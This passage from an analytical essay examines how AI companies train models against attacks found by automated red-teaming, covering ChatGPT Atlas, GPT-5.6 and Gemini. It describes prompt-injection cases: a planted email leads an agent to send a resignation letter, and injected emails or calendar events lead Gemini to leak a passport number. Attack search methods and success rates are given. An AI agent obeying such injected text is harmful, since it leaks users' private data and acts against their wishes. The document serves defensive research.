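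GPT-Red had less practice with images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. This matches the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Astra did better, including against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. Half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which makes them a better test of generalization than most of the GPT-5.6 tests.

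### From a discovered attack to an update for ChatGPT Atlas

Seven months before the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI described how it had used a similar attacker to protect the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. One of the attacks it found was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets out the cycle that follows such a discovery:

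1. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns everything the agent thought and did. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, often several times.
2. When this turns up a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that the agent currently fails on.
3. OpenAI releases the new version. The December 2025 update went to all Atlas users.
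4. Engineers use the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards around the model.

OpenAI can also start the cycle with techniques it sees real attackers using.

OpenAI's description of the second step is its clearest statement that it prioritizes failures. Doing this properly means retesting attacks as the agent changes, but OpenAI doesn't say how often it does so, or whether it ever retests an attack that the agent has learned to resist. It also gives no success rates from before and after the update.

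### Gemini before and after adversarial training

Google DeepMind published such figures for Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tests simulated a user who asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar event. The text contains an injection that tells the model to leak private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know what is in the conversation, so the same injection has to work in many different ones.

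To build the training data, they used three search methods to find successful injections. TAP and Actor-Critic use language models to revise the wording, while Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help. A language model then turned the results into many thousands of new injections in different styles and situations, much as Peng and colleagues did for guardrails. To get safe answers, they ran Gemini on the same attacks with a warning in its prompt and kept the answers in which it ignored the injection and finished the user's task. Training on Gemini's own answers keeps the model close to its normal behavior, so it is less likely to lose other skills. They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers.

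The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar. Shi and colleagues then reran all three searches against the newly trained Gemini 2.5. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the best injection each search found, measured on conversations the search hadn't used.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
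|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. (Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is 47 percentage points, or a little more than half.) Resistance to random tokens carried over completely to the calendar, but resistance to TAP hardly did, so an attacker writing in ordinary language could still get the passport number almost every time.

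Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than against new ones. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimized against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers note that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they hadn't also searched for new attacks.

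The warning was also very effective by itself. Adding it to Gemini 2.0 lowered the attack success rate of TAP's calendar attack from 100% to 10.8%. Gemini 2.5 with the warning reached 6.2%. In this one test, an instruction in the prompt lowered the rate far more than adversarial training did, although it could also stop the model from sharing private information when the user wants it to.

### Failures that never enter training

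Changing the prompt is quicker than training a model, and companies sometimes do it first. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that it dealt with most of the child-safety weaknesses found in testing by updating the model's instructions on claude.ai, and that it planned to address them when training later models. Anthropic's guardrail experiment also used failures to improve a filter around the model, training it on variants of earlier red-team attacks.

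OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, before releasing GPT-5.6. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, applies a fix and retests. But the fix may be outside the model's weights, and OpenAI lists better coverage of universal jailbreaks among the improvements to GPT-5.6's system-level safeguards. So a company can keep a long list of failures and train on only some of them.

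### What the companies disclose about their buffers

The table covers the three cases in which a company describes training a model on the attacks it found.

| Question | GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Atlas | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the training attacks? | GPT-Red, after its own training | An attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Three search methods and a model that writes variants |
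| How many does the company store? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Many thousands, with no exact figure |
| How does it choose among them? | The weaker half, for indirect injections | Current failures first, with no formula | Successful attacks for which it has a good answer |
| When does it evict one? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| What does it hold out? | Stronger attacks, whole datasets and agentic coding | Undisclosed | The calendar tool, conversations and private details |

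None of these accounts shows that the company uses a full failure buffer, with priorities that change as the model learns. They are equally consistent with generating a large set of attacks for each model, training on it once, and starting again for the next model.

OpenAI keeps old attacks for testing. The assorted test set comes from past runs, and before releasing Astra the company checked it against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This resembles an archive of solved cases, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it returns an old attack to training when a model fails the check. It has also stopped publishing results for two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do so well on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on one and 91% on the other. Dropping them makes sense for measuring progress, but outsiders can no longer see whether a later model starts failing them again.

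### Why before-and-after results can't isolate replay

Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in much more than adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. If so, adversarial training helped more than the table suggests. Other changes could have made Gemini 2.5 harder to attack, and the published rates don't show how much each change contributed.

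For OpenAI's models, the older model is also a poor control. GPT-Red's predecessors supplied attacks for every production model since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Both models in the sixfold comparison had probably trained on attacks of this kind, so the result measures progress from one generation of attackers to the next. GPT-5.1 predates this training, but it is several releases older than GPT-5.6.

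The choice of test prompts can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built Astra's fixed jailbreak test from prompts that attackers had written to beat its earlier models, and it warns that those models' low scores are expected. A new model with different weaknesses would have an advantage on such a test, even if a fresh search for jailbreaks could break that model just as easily as the earlier ones.

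Even a perfect measurement of adversarial training's overall effect wouldn't show how much replay contributed. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 new attacks, repeats each once, and sees the attack success rate fall from 20% to 5%. The repeats might account for most of that improvement or none of it.

Wallace and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment, a smaller study, before training GPT-Red at full scale. They trained a small GPT-5-series defender against each of three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could test its drafts, and one that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on held-out tests. OpenAI could use the same setup to test replay by training a second defender against the learning attacker, with the same number of conversations but a third of the new attacks in each batch replaced with old ones.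 It would then need to test both defenders with an attacker that neither had trained against, and rerun the early attacks at the end to see which defender had forgotten more of them.
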